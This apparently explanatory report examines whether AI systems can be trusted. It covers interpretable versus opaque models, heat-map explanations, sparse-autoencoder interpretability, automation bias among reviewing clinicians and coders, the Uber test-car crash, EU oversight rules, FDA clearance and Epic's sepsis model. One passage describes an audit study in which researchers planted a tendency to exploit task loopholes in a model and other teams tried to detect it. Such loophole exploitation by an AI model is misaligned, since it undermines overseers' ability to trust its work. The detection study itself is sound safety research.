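If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. This keeps the list short enough for a judge to read and dispute. Short lists also make clerical mistakes less likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, while a form with three entries has a 3% chance.

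The comparison is good evidence against COMPAS but weak evidence about neural networks. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and people could probably read it if its owner did not keep it secret. Beating it shows that a court doesn't need 130 factors, but it doesn't show that a readable model could replace a neural network that analyzes X-rays.

Images are the hard case for Rudin's argument because a single pixel means nothing by itself. She believes designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, and she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a completely opaque model. Babic and colleagues think that requiring all models to be readable would mean giving up deep learning and whatever benefits it brings. They are probably closer to the truth than Rudin about pedestrian detectors, but only part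 of a car's software needs to be opaque. A carmaker can use a network to detect objects and written rules to decide when to brake.

Rudin also proposed requiring companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This modest requirement would replace a general argument about accuracy with a figure for the specific task. A readable model may sometimes be preferable even if it is less accurate. Babic and colleagues give the example of a system that decides which patients get scarce dialysis machines, where fairness requires clear rules that people can know in advance.

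### Why explanations added afterwards can mislead

Many companies keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain its outputs. One common method fits a simple model to the opaque model's answers, often only for cases similar to the one being explained. Another produces a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Rudin disagrees with Babic and colleagues about opaque models, but both distrust such explanations.

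Rudin argues that such explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model. This doesn't quite follow, since a summary can leave out detail and still be true, as when someone says that a detector ignores everything above the horizon. In practice, though, a user who sees only the summary can't tell whether it is true. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, the user doesn't know in which cases it disagrees.

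Even an explanation that always predicts the model's answer may give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in the data. A second program, meant to explain the model, could reproduce most of its predictions from race alone. The explanation would be that the model used race, and a lawyer who relied on it would challenge the use of race instead of the use of age and criminal record.

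Heat maps have a different fault. They show which parts of an image a model used, but not how it used them. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat map for why a picture might show a husky looks almost the same as the one for why it might show a flute. Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison on chest X-rays in which they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of disease.

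Babic and colleagues call the false impression of insight that methods for explaining AI outputs can give "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels in an image may produce a very different explanation. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accepted in 2021 that these methods can help people study how a model behaves in general, but argued that they don't help people judge a single output, because users can't tell whether the explanation makes sense and fall back on intuition.

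Cinà and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, a doctor doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. If the explanation instead names a patient's glucose level, the doctor knows what that is and can ask whether it should matter. The reply is fair for models that use patient records, though the explanation still has to reflect accurately how the model reached its output.

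### Do explanations help people notice a bad model?

A randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital clinicians in 2022 and 2023. According to The Hospitalist, each clinician judged nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged the first two cases without AI and were right about 73% of the time. Six cases came with a model's predictions, and 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations.

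Some predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. The explanations were heat maps, which for this model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the 73% baseline.

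| Predictions came from | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| A standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| A biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Jabbour had expected clinicians to see that the model was relying on the wrong part of the X-ray and to ignore the model, but most of the harm remained. A doctor who sees a highlighted collarbone still has to work out that the model is estimating age, and then that age is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. The clinicians were not imaging specialists and took part through a web survey, so radiologists at work might do better.

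The heat maps in this experiment failed to protect clinicians, but there is no sign that they made things worse. People still sometimes cite the experiment as evidence that explanations do harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the 9.1-point fall among clinicians who saw explanations but omits the larger fall among those who did not.

With heat maps, a clinician gains 4.4 points on an ordinary case and loses 9.1 on a biased one, so AI helps these clinicians overall only if biased cases make up less than about a third of the total (4.4 / (4.4 + 9.1)). In other studies too, the quality of the advice seems to matter more than the explanation. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, found that the correctness of the AI and clinicians' existing attitudes to it had the most consistent effects, ahead of explainability.

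An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons supports the same conclusion. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. Adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, a further gain small enough to be chance. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports these results and rates the experiment among the more reliable studies.

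More recent work finds that the effect depends on who reads the explanation. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes a 2026 skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues. Every type of explanation improved the accuracy of people without medical training, largely because they deferred to the AI. Explanations written by a language model were especially persuasive. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that the people without medical training were also more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better.

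Some results are more favourable. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image than with explanations based on typical examples. It also cites Gaube and colleagues, who found that less experienced clinicians benefited most. This is consistent with the skin experiment, because people who know less have more reason to follow the AI, so their accuracy depends more on whether it is right.

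Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. Yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. Without a figure for the same diagnoses presented without explanations, we can't tell whether the explanations caused this trust, but they did not prevent it. An explanation can make people more willing to rely on a system without helping them judge when to trust it.

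Developers are better placed to use explanations than clinicians, because they can study thousands of them before anyone depends on the model. Rudin cites a team led by Zech that noticed its network was responding to the word "portable" on X-ray images. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to move, so the word can be a clue to illness. Rudin says even an explanation method would have exposed this. According to *Mask of Truth*, image models that rely on such shortcuts can look better in evaluations than they are, and then do poorly on data from elsewhere.

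### What can researchers see inside a model?

Amodei places his hopes in *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to identify the steps a trained network carries out. Rudin wants people to build models that are readable from the start, whereas researchers in this field start with an opaque model and analyze its parts.

The obvious place to begin is the individual neuron, one of the small units that make up a network. In early image models, researchers found some that responded to recognisable things such as wheels or cars. Most neurons in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Researchers now separate these with a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates the activity of a group of neurons, *a*, as a sum:

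a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. The method forces nearly all the strengths to zero, so only a few features account for any one input. Many features match ideas people can name. Amodei mentions one for music that expresses discontent.

Features provide better evidence than a heat map because researchers can change them and observe the effect. When Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which shows that the feature affects what the model does. They have also traced some sequences of features. In one, a model that was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas activated a feature for Texas and then one for Austin.

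Coverage is the main weakness. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, they had found at most about 3%. They had traced only a small number of the sequences, by hand, and expected millions to exist. The sum above is also approximate, and what it leaves out could matter in the case an engineer cares about.

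Anthropic has tried using these methods to find faults. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But these teams knew the model had a flaw. An engineer who examines a braking system before approval doesn't know whether it has one, and has to decide what to conclude if the search finds nothing.

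In 2025 Amodei was willing to bet that within five to ten years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. As of October 2026, it has at most fifteen months left to do so, and detecting most problems would still not set a limit on what a system can do. Amodei also thought it was too early to require such examinations by law, because it wasn't clear what a law should ask for.

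Buyers face a similar difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies favour interpretable systems for high-stakes work, but acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently hard, that the research has sceptics, and that safety also requires other measures. An organisation that has to approve a neural network now can use interpretability methods to look for faults, but not to certify that there are none.

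### What understanding adds to testing

Engineers can often predict how a well-understood system will behave in conditions that nobody has tried. A car's shortest stopping distance, ignoring reaction time, is roughly

d = v² / (2μg),

where *v* is the speed, *μ* is the grip between tyre and road, and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour on a dry road, with a grip of 0.8, this gives about 12 metres. On ice, with a grip of 0.1, it gives about 98 metres. An engineer who has tested only on dry roads can still know that the car needs far more room on ice. Nobody has a comparable formula for how many pedestrians a detector will miss in snow.

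Partial understanding of a system can be enough to make a useful prediction about it. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated people with asthma as lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. More test cases from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. But if a hospital had used the network to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that made the predictions true. Someone who knew how the network treated asthma could have foreseen this before any patients died.

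A defender of opaque models can reply that the network was right about patients who received the usual care, and that hospitals should use a model only for the task on which it has been validated. This is a good rule. Validated accuracy is a reasonable basis for relying on a system nobody understands when conditions stay close to those of the tests and failures are common enough to measure. It is less useful when conditions change unnoticed or when important failures are too rare to show up in a test. People who rely on the system then need some other reason to expect it to keep working.

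Examining a model's inner workings is better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Once engineers know that a network responds to the word "portable" on X-rays, they can predict trouble at any hospital that labels its X-rays differently. But if they find no shortcuts, the network may still have one that their methods can't detect. They can use what they do find to choose the next test, such as running the same X-rays again with the word covered up.

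## Does human checking make up for the lack of trust?

An organisation that wants to use a system it doubts usually has a person supervise it. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already read, or a driver sits behind the wheel of a car that steers itself. This works well for programmers and chip designers, who check an AI tool's code before anyone relies on it. Elsewhere, its success depends on how many of the system's errors the person catches.

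A reviewer needs enough time to catch an error before the output takes effect. Nobody has time to review a pedestrian detector's outputs one by one. The reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the system, such as the original scan, because otherwise they can judge only whether the output sounds plausible. A doctor who sees only a language model's summary of a patient's record has time to review it but nothing to compare it with. Reviewers also need the skill to recognise an error and the authority to overrule the system without getting into trouble for the delay.

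### How much error does a reviewer let through?

Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors. The share of cases that are still wrong after review is

e × (1 − c).

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 0.5% of cases are still wrong after review. Suppose the supplier then reduces the system's error rate to 2%, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, relaxes and catches only 30% of the errors. Now 1.4% of cases are wrong after review, nearly three times as many as before the improvement. To stay at 0.5%, the reviewer would have to catch 75% of the errors.

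These numbers are made up, but automation bias is a real tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Reviewers also have an understandable reason to relax, since checking takes time and most checks find nothing. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day would see two errors a day from the improved system. If the system were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, they would see about one error every 100 working days and get very little practice at spotting them.

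The formula also leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly changes a share *f* of the correct outputs, the total becomes

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f.

If the relaxed reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the improved system's correct outputs, about 2.4% of cases end up wrong, more than the 2% the system would get wrong with no reviewer. The reviewer may still be worth having if the errors they catch are much more dangerous than the ones they introduce.

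### Do experts notice wrong advice?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists rated those 40 images correctly. The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

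| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. Weighting the two columns by the number of images gives the radiologists overall scores of about 62%, 64% and 71%. Only the most experienced group did better than copying, and only slightly. The others followed most of the wrong suggestions and also made mistakes on images where the suggestion was right.

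The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from the suggestions, because the radiologists did not rate the same images without them. The 12 images may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the system was simulated, so the results describe how people respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they work with a real product. The experiment could have overstated the problem, because a hospital is unlikely to keep a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, or understated it, because a tool that is wrong less often might make its users even less alert.

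Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 cases with and without AI. On scans where the software had falsely marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers called 63% normal without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% normal both times. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

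Doctors in ordinary practice also miss some wrong advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that software had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. They therefore corrected about three-quarters of the errors, a far larger share than the radiologists did in the experiment.

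Training in AI does not seem to be enough protection by itself. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians who use a language model. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

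*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians in the trial who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the whole loss came from the three cases with faulty recommendations, it averaged about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

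The physicians did not simply copy the AI, though. Those given faulty recommendations still put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, whereas copying all six recommendations would have scored only 50% if every planted error concerned the main diagnosis. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial doesn't show whether either did better than it would have without AI.

### Reviewing code written by AI

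Code reviewers say they respond to AI much more cautiously than these experiments on doctors would suggest. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, asking each the same questions about code changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
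| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if they can't verify part of it in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The move away from tests makes sense if the AI wrote the tests too. A coding agent can write the same mistaken interpretation of a requirement into both the code and the test, which then passes. Such a test doesn't check the code independently, so the reviewer needs other evidence. Respondents were also less likely to ask for clarification of AI-written changes, perhaps because the submitter may not understand them. Among those who found AI-written code harder to approve, the most common reason was that it didn't account for the project's context, such as undocumented constraints or earlier decisions.

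*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found similar caution about changes that had already passed automated tests. For changes meant to tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents were less willing to accept AI-written code than human-written code without further explanation, and 21 were more willing. Both surveys always asked about human-written code first, which may have encouraged respondents to contrast the two.

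Neither survey tested whether these reviewers catch more errors. Singh and others came closer in an experiment that Rahman and colleagues describe. Singh's team asked 385 developers whether to accept a code revision and varied whether the label attributed it to a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. This suggests that reviewers who say they hold AI-written code to a higher standard may not do so in practice, at least for small changes. Fewer than half of the developers in Sonar's survey said they always verified AI code, and Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found many agent-written changes in public projects had no human review.

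### The driver of Uber's test car

A code reviewer can usually take as long as the code requires, but a person supervising a moving car has to notice a problem as it happens, often after hours in which nothing went wrong.

In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was behind the wheel and could have braked at any time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not correctly predict her path. The driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

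The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the loss of attention that comes with supervising a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier, and it rarely reviewed the recordings from the cameras pointed at its drivers.

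The car's design also depended on the driver's attention but did little to support it. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was in control, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. When Uber's software first recognised the danger, it waited for a second instead of braking hard, partly to avoid braking for false alarms. It sounded an alert only about 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a driver relying on it to react. The driver had authority over the car and presumably the skill to stop it, so the main weakness was attention, which is the hardest of the three to maintain when nothing happens.

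Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge the company. A human supervisor can therefore bear most of the blame for a system's failure even when the company could have predicted that the supervision would fail.

### Can people lose the skill to check?

A person who relies on a machine for long enough may also get worse at the task, and so worse at spotting the machine's mistakes. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their software marks possible polyps, or growths, on the screen during the examination.

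The Hospitalist reports that four centres in Poland introduced the AI software at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

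The doctors were still using AI for other patients, so this isn't what happens when a hospital takes AI away, though people sometimes describe it that way. The doctors may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear and looked less carefully when none could. That habit might disappear quickly once the software had gone. The study was also observational, so another change between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients, could explain part of the fall.

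In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues did take the AI software away. Thirteen doctors in Norway performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after using it. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
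| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times their odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. But the studies counted different growths, and the experienced Norwegians had gained nothing from the software. They may have paid it too little attention to come to depend on it. Among the inexperienced doctors, ordinary learning over about a year and a half could have hidden some loss of skill.

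Another Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that trainees taught with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those taught without it, but it followed only six doctors. Overall, there is some evidence that people check less carefully while AI is available, but little that they permanently lose the ability.

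### Rejecting advice that is right

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a system that is correct. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called one form of this *algorithm aversion*. In most of their experiments, people used business students' applications to predict how well the students would do, and could earn money for accuracy. Some first saw how a statistical model performed on the same task. Everyone then chose whether to base their earnings on the model's predictions or on a person's. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

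People seem to forgive another person's errors more easily than a machine's. Judging a machine-learning component more harshly can be reasonable, since one strange error may reveal a fault that will recur. In these experiments, though, participants had seen a record of many predictions in which the model did better.

Doctors may lose much more by ignoring a good model than by following a bad one. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and others only their usual resources. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 doctors was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without access, so the doctors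 with access gained almost nothing from a source of much better answers.

This isn't necessarily because they distrusted it. The researchers wrote the instructions for the model when it worked alone, but the doctors had to write their own and may not have known how to write effective ones. The cases were also written summaries, with the relevant facts already selected. A model's lead may be smaller with a real patient, who has to be examined and asked the right questions.

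In a later experiment, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Allowing adjustments is useful when staff refuse to use a good tool, but the finding also shows that being able to override a system can make people comfortable with it without improving its results.

### When do people and AI do better together?

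*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse when the AI was better. It also did worse on average in tasks where people made decisions, but there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image.

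One explanation is that people have to know when to overrule the system. Suppose a radiologist and a model each find 80 out of 100 cancers. If they miss the same 20, they can find no more than 80 together. If their misses are independent, they find about 96 between them. But to reach 96, the radiologist has to accept the model's answer in exactly the cases where their own is wrong. People who are better than the model at the task are also likely to be better at recognising its mistakes.

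Human checking helps if the output is easy to check. The colonoscopy software draws a box around a possible polyp, and the doctor can look at that spot and decide. This may be why the inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with it. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* describes a larger set of 17,604 colonoscopies, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of examinations with AI and 27.3% without. The gain was mainly in very small growths, with no improvement in advanced ones, which matter more. When the software misses a polyp, the doctor has no box to check, and so still has to search the rest of the bowel.

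*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to verify. That is unfortunate, because hard-to-verify outputs are often the ones on which an organisation most wants a second opinion.

Reviewers also do better when they are shown where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second trial similar to Qazi and colleagues', gave 72 physicians trained in using AI recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of the six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

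The traffic light gave the physicians information that did not come from the system they were checking. But researchers had planted the errors, so there was no reason for the other three models to share them. When a model makes a mistake that nobody planted, others trained on similar text may make the same one, and the light would then be green. The method needs a trial with errors the models make naturally.

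### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Cars and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws instead, but the EU has to take the requirements of Article 14 into account when it writes new rules for AI under those laws.

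Several of these requirements are fairly easy to meet. Providers can build a stop button and document the system's known limits, and employers can give staff the authority to use the button. Training can also make staff aware of automation bias, but the evidence suggests that awareness isn't enough. The physicians in Pakistan had just completed a course on evaluating AI output, but faulty recommendations still lowered their scores.

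Effective human oversight seems possible when the reviewer has time and can look at something other than the AI's answer, as with code or a scan. It seems unrealistic when the system acts within a second or is almost never wrong, unless the person's role is to decide when to switch it on and to monitor its record over many cases.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each missed 30% of false matches and their errors were independent, both would miss only 9%. But both look at the same two pictures, and a stranger who looks enough like the suspect for the software to report a match may well fool both of them.

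Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. An organisation could measure that share by planting known errors among real outputs, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to X-rays of luggage. If staff caught 60 out of 100 planted errors, their true rate of catching such errors would probably be between about 50% and 70%. The planted errors would have to resemble the system's own errors, including those nobody has noticed yet.

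## How has doubt shaped the use of AI in medicine?

The doctor who checks an AI system's output is usually the last of several people who could have kept the system from being used on patients. Suppose a company builds software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. In the United States, the company must satisfy the regulator, the FDA, and find a hospital willing to install the software. Doctors then decide whether to act on what it flags. The FDA mostly sees test results supplied by the company. The hospital can see how the software performs on its own patients, if it checks, and the doctor sees one alert at a time.

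### What the FDA asks for

AI devices can reach the American market by three routes, according to an FDA bulletin: 510(k) clearance, De Novo and premarket approval. For 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, meaning that the two have the same intended use and any technical differences raise no new kinds of questions about safety. De Novo is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no suitable predecessor. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices, and the company must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

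FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 entries (96%) on the FDA's list of AI devices had gone through 510(k). By the update of 4 September 2026, the list had grown to 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), an AI software vendor. At the end of 2025, about three-quarters of the devices were for radiology. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because it relies on AI-related terms in the agency's public decision summaries.

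A comparison with an earlier device can involve serious testing, for example on several hundred scans that experts have already read, but a device can pass without evidence that patients do better. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites a review of the public summaries for 691 cleared devices, in which 1.6% included data from randomised trials and under 1% included patient outcomes. Some companies may have had better evidence that the summaries didn't disclose. Companies later recalled 5.8% of the devices, though a recall can mean a software correction rather than withdrawal. A hospital deciding whether to buy a device often has little more information than its public summary.

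Clearance suits products that stay the same, but companies want to retrain their models. A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company agree on certain changes with the FDA in advance. The plan describes the changes, how the company will test each new version, and how it has assessed the risks. If a retrained stroke detector passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without a new submission. IntuitionLabs dates the final guidance on these plans to August 2025.

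These plans partly answer the complaint that a supplier can replace a model under the same name without anyone outside knowing what the supplier checked. But they cover only changes the company foresaw, and they depend on the quality of the tests.

### What hospitals check

A hospital can't learn from FDA clearance how a model will perform on its patients. It needs a local evaluation, in which it runs the model on its own data and compares the predictions with what happened.

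Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to study how many hospitals evaluate their predictive models. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, 65% of US hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on local data and 44% for bias. About a quarter of all hospitals (0.65 × 0.39 ≈ 0.25) therefore used predictive models without checking their accuracy on local data.

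Some of these models only help with billing or scheduling, where a wrong prediction does little harm. However, the 61% may make practice look better than it is. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* presents the study as one of checks before deployment, but a hospital that first evaluated its models after a year of use could still count towards the 61%.

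The University of Minnesota reports that hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to evaluate their models. Nong pointed out that many of these hospitals can design models for their own patients, while poorer ones buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit theirs. Poorer hospitals therefore have more reason to evaluate their models, but often lack the money and staff to do so.

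Small hospitals also have too few cases to show whether a model does better or worse than its supplier claims. If a hospital sees 50 patients with a condition in a year and the model identifies 30 of them, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%.

### What doctors say would convince them

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), says that 81% use AI in their practices. That figure includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), puts actual use at 72%. Use on that measure has still grown quickly, from 48% in 2024.

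About three-quarters of physicians (76%) said AI gave them at least some advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. This measures usefulness rather than trust. *Three-fourths of Physicians Believe in AI* (2026) cites another survey, from Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 94% of physicians were using AI or interested in it and 71% worried about its accuracy and reliability. Like the programmers surveyed, most physicians seem to both want the tools and doubt them.

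The AMA also asked physicians what would help them adopt AI. Of those surveyed, 88% said validation of safety and efficacy by a trusted entity, with monitoring over time, was important, and 86% said the same of data privacy assurances. Only 48% rated a recommendation from leaders in their practice or specialty as important, and 44% rated use by other physicians they knew as important. People may underestimate how much their colleagues influence them, so the last two figures are probably the least reliable.

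Physicians ranked clear liability rules first among possible regulations for increasing trust in AI and its adoption, ahead of monitoring after release and more FDA oversight. Liability rules change who pays when a model is wrong without making it more accurate, so a doctor could become more willing to use a system even if their view of its error rate stayed the same.

The report gives no separate figures for radiologists, although most cleared devices are for their specialty. Only 17% of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, but many of them rarely read scans, so that figure is a poor measure of how widely radiologists use it.

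### The sepsis model that spread before anyone outside had tested it

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment improves the chance of survival, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model that calculated each patient's risk of sepsis from their electronic record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals began using the model, although it had not gone through FDA clearance and they had little evidence of how well it worked beyond Epic's own figures.

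Epic described the model's performance by the area under the curve, or AUC:

AUC = Pr(score of a random patient with sepsis > score of a random patient without it).

According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, on a scale where a coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. When Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model in 2021 on about 38,000 of the university's own hospitalisations, it scored 0.63.

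At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations, and about 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis.

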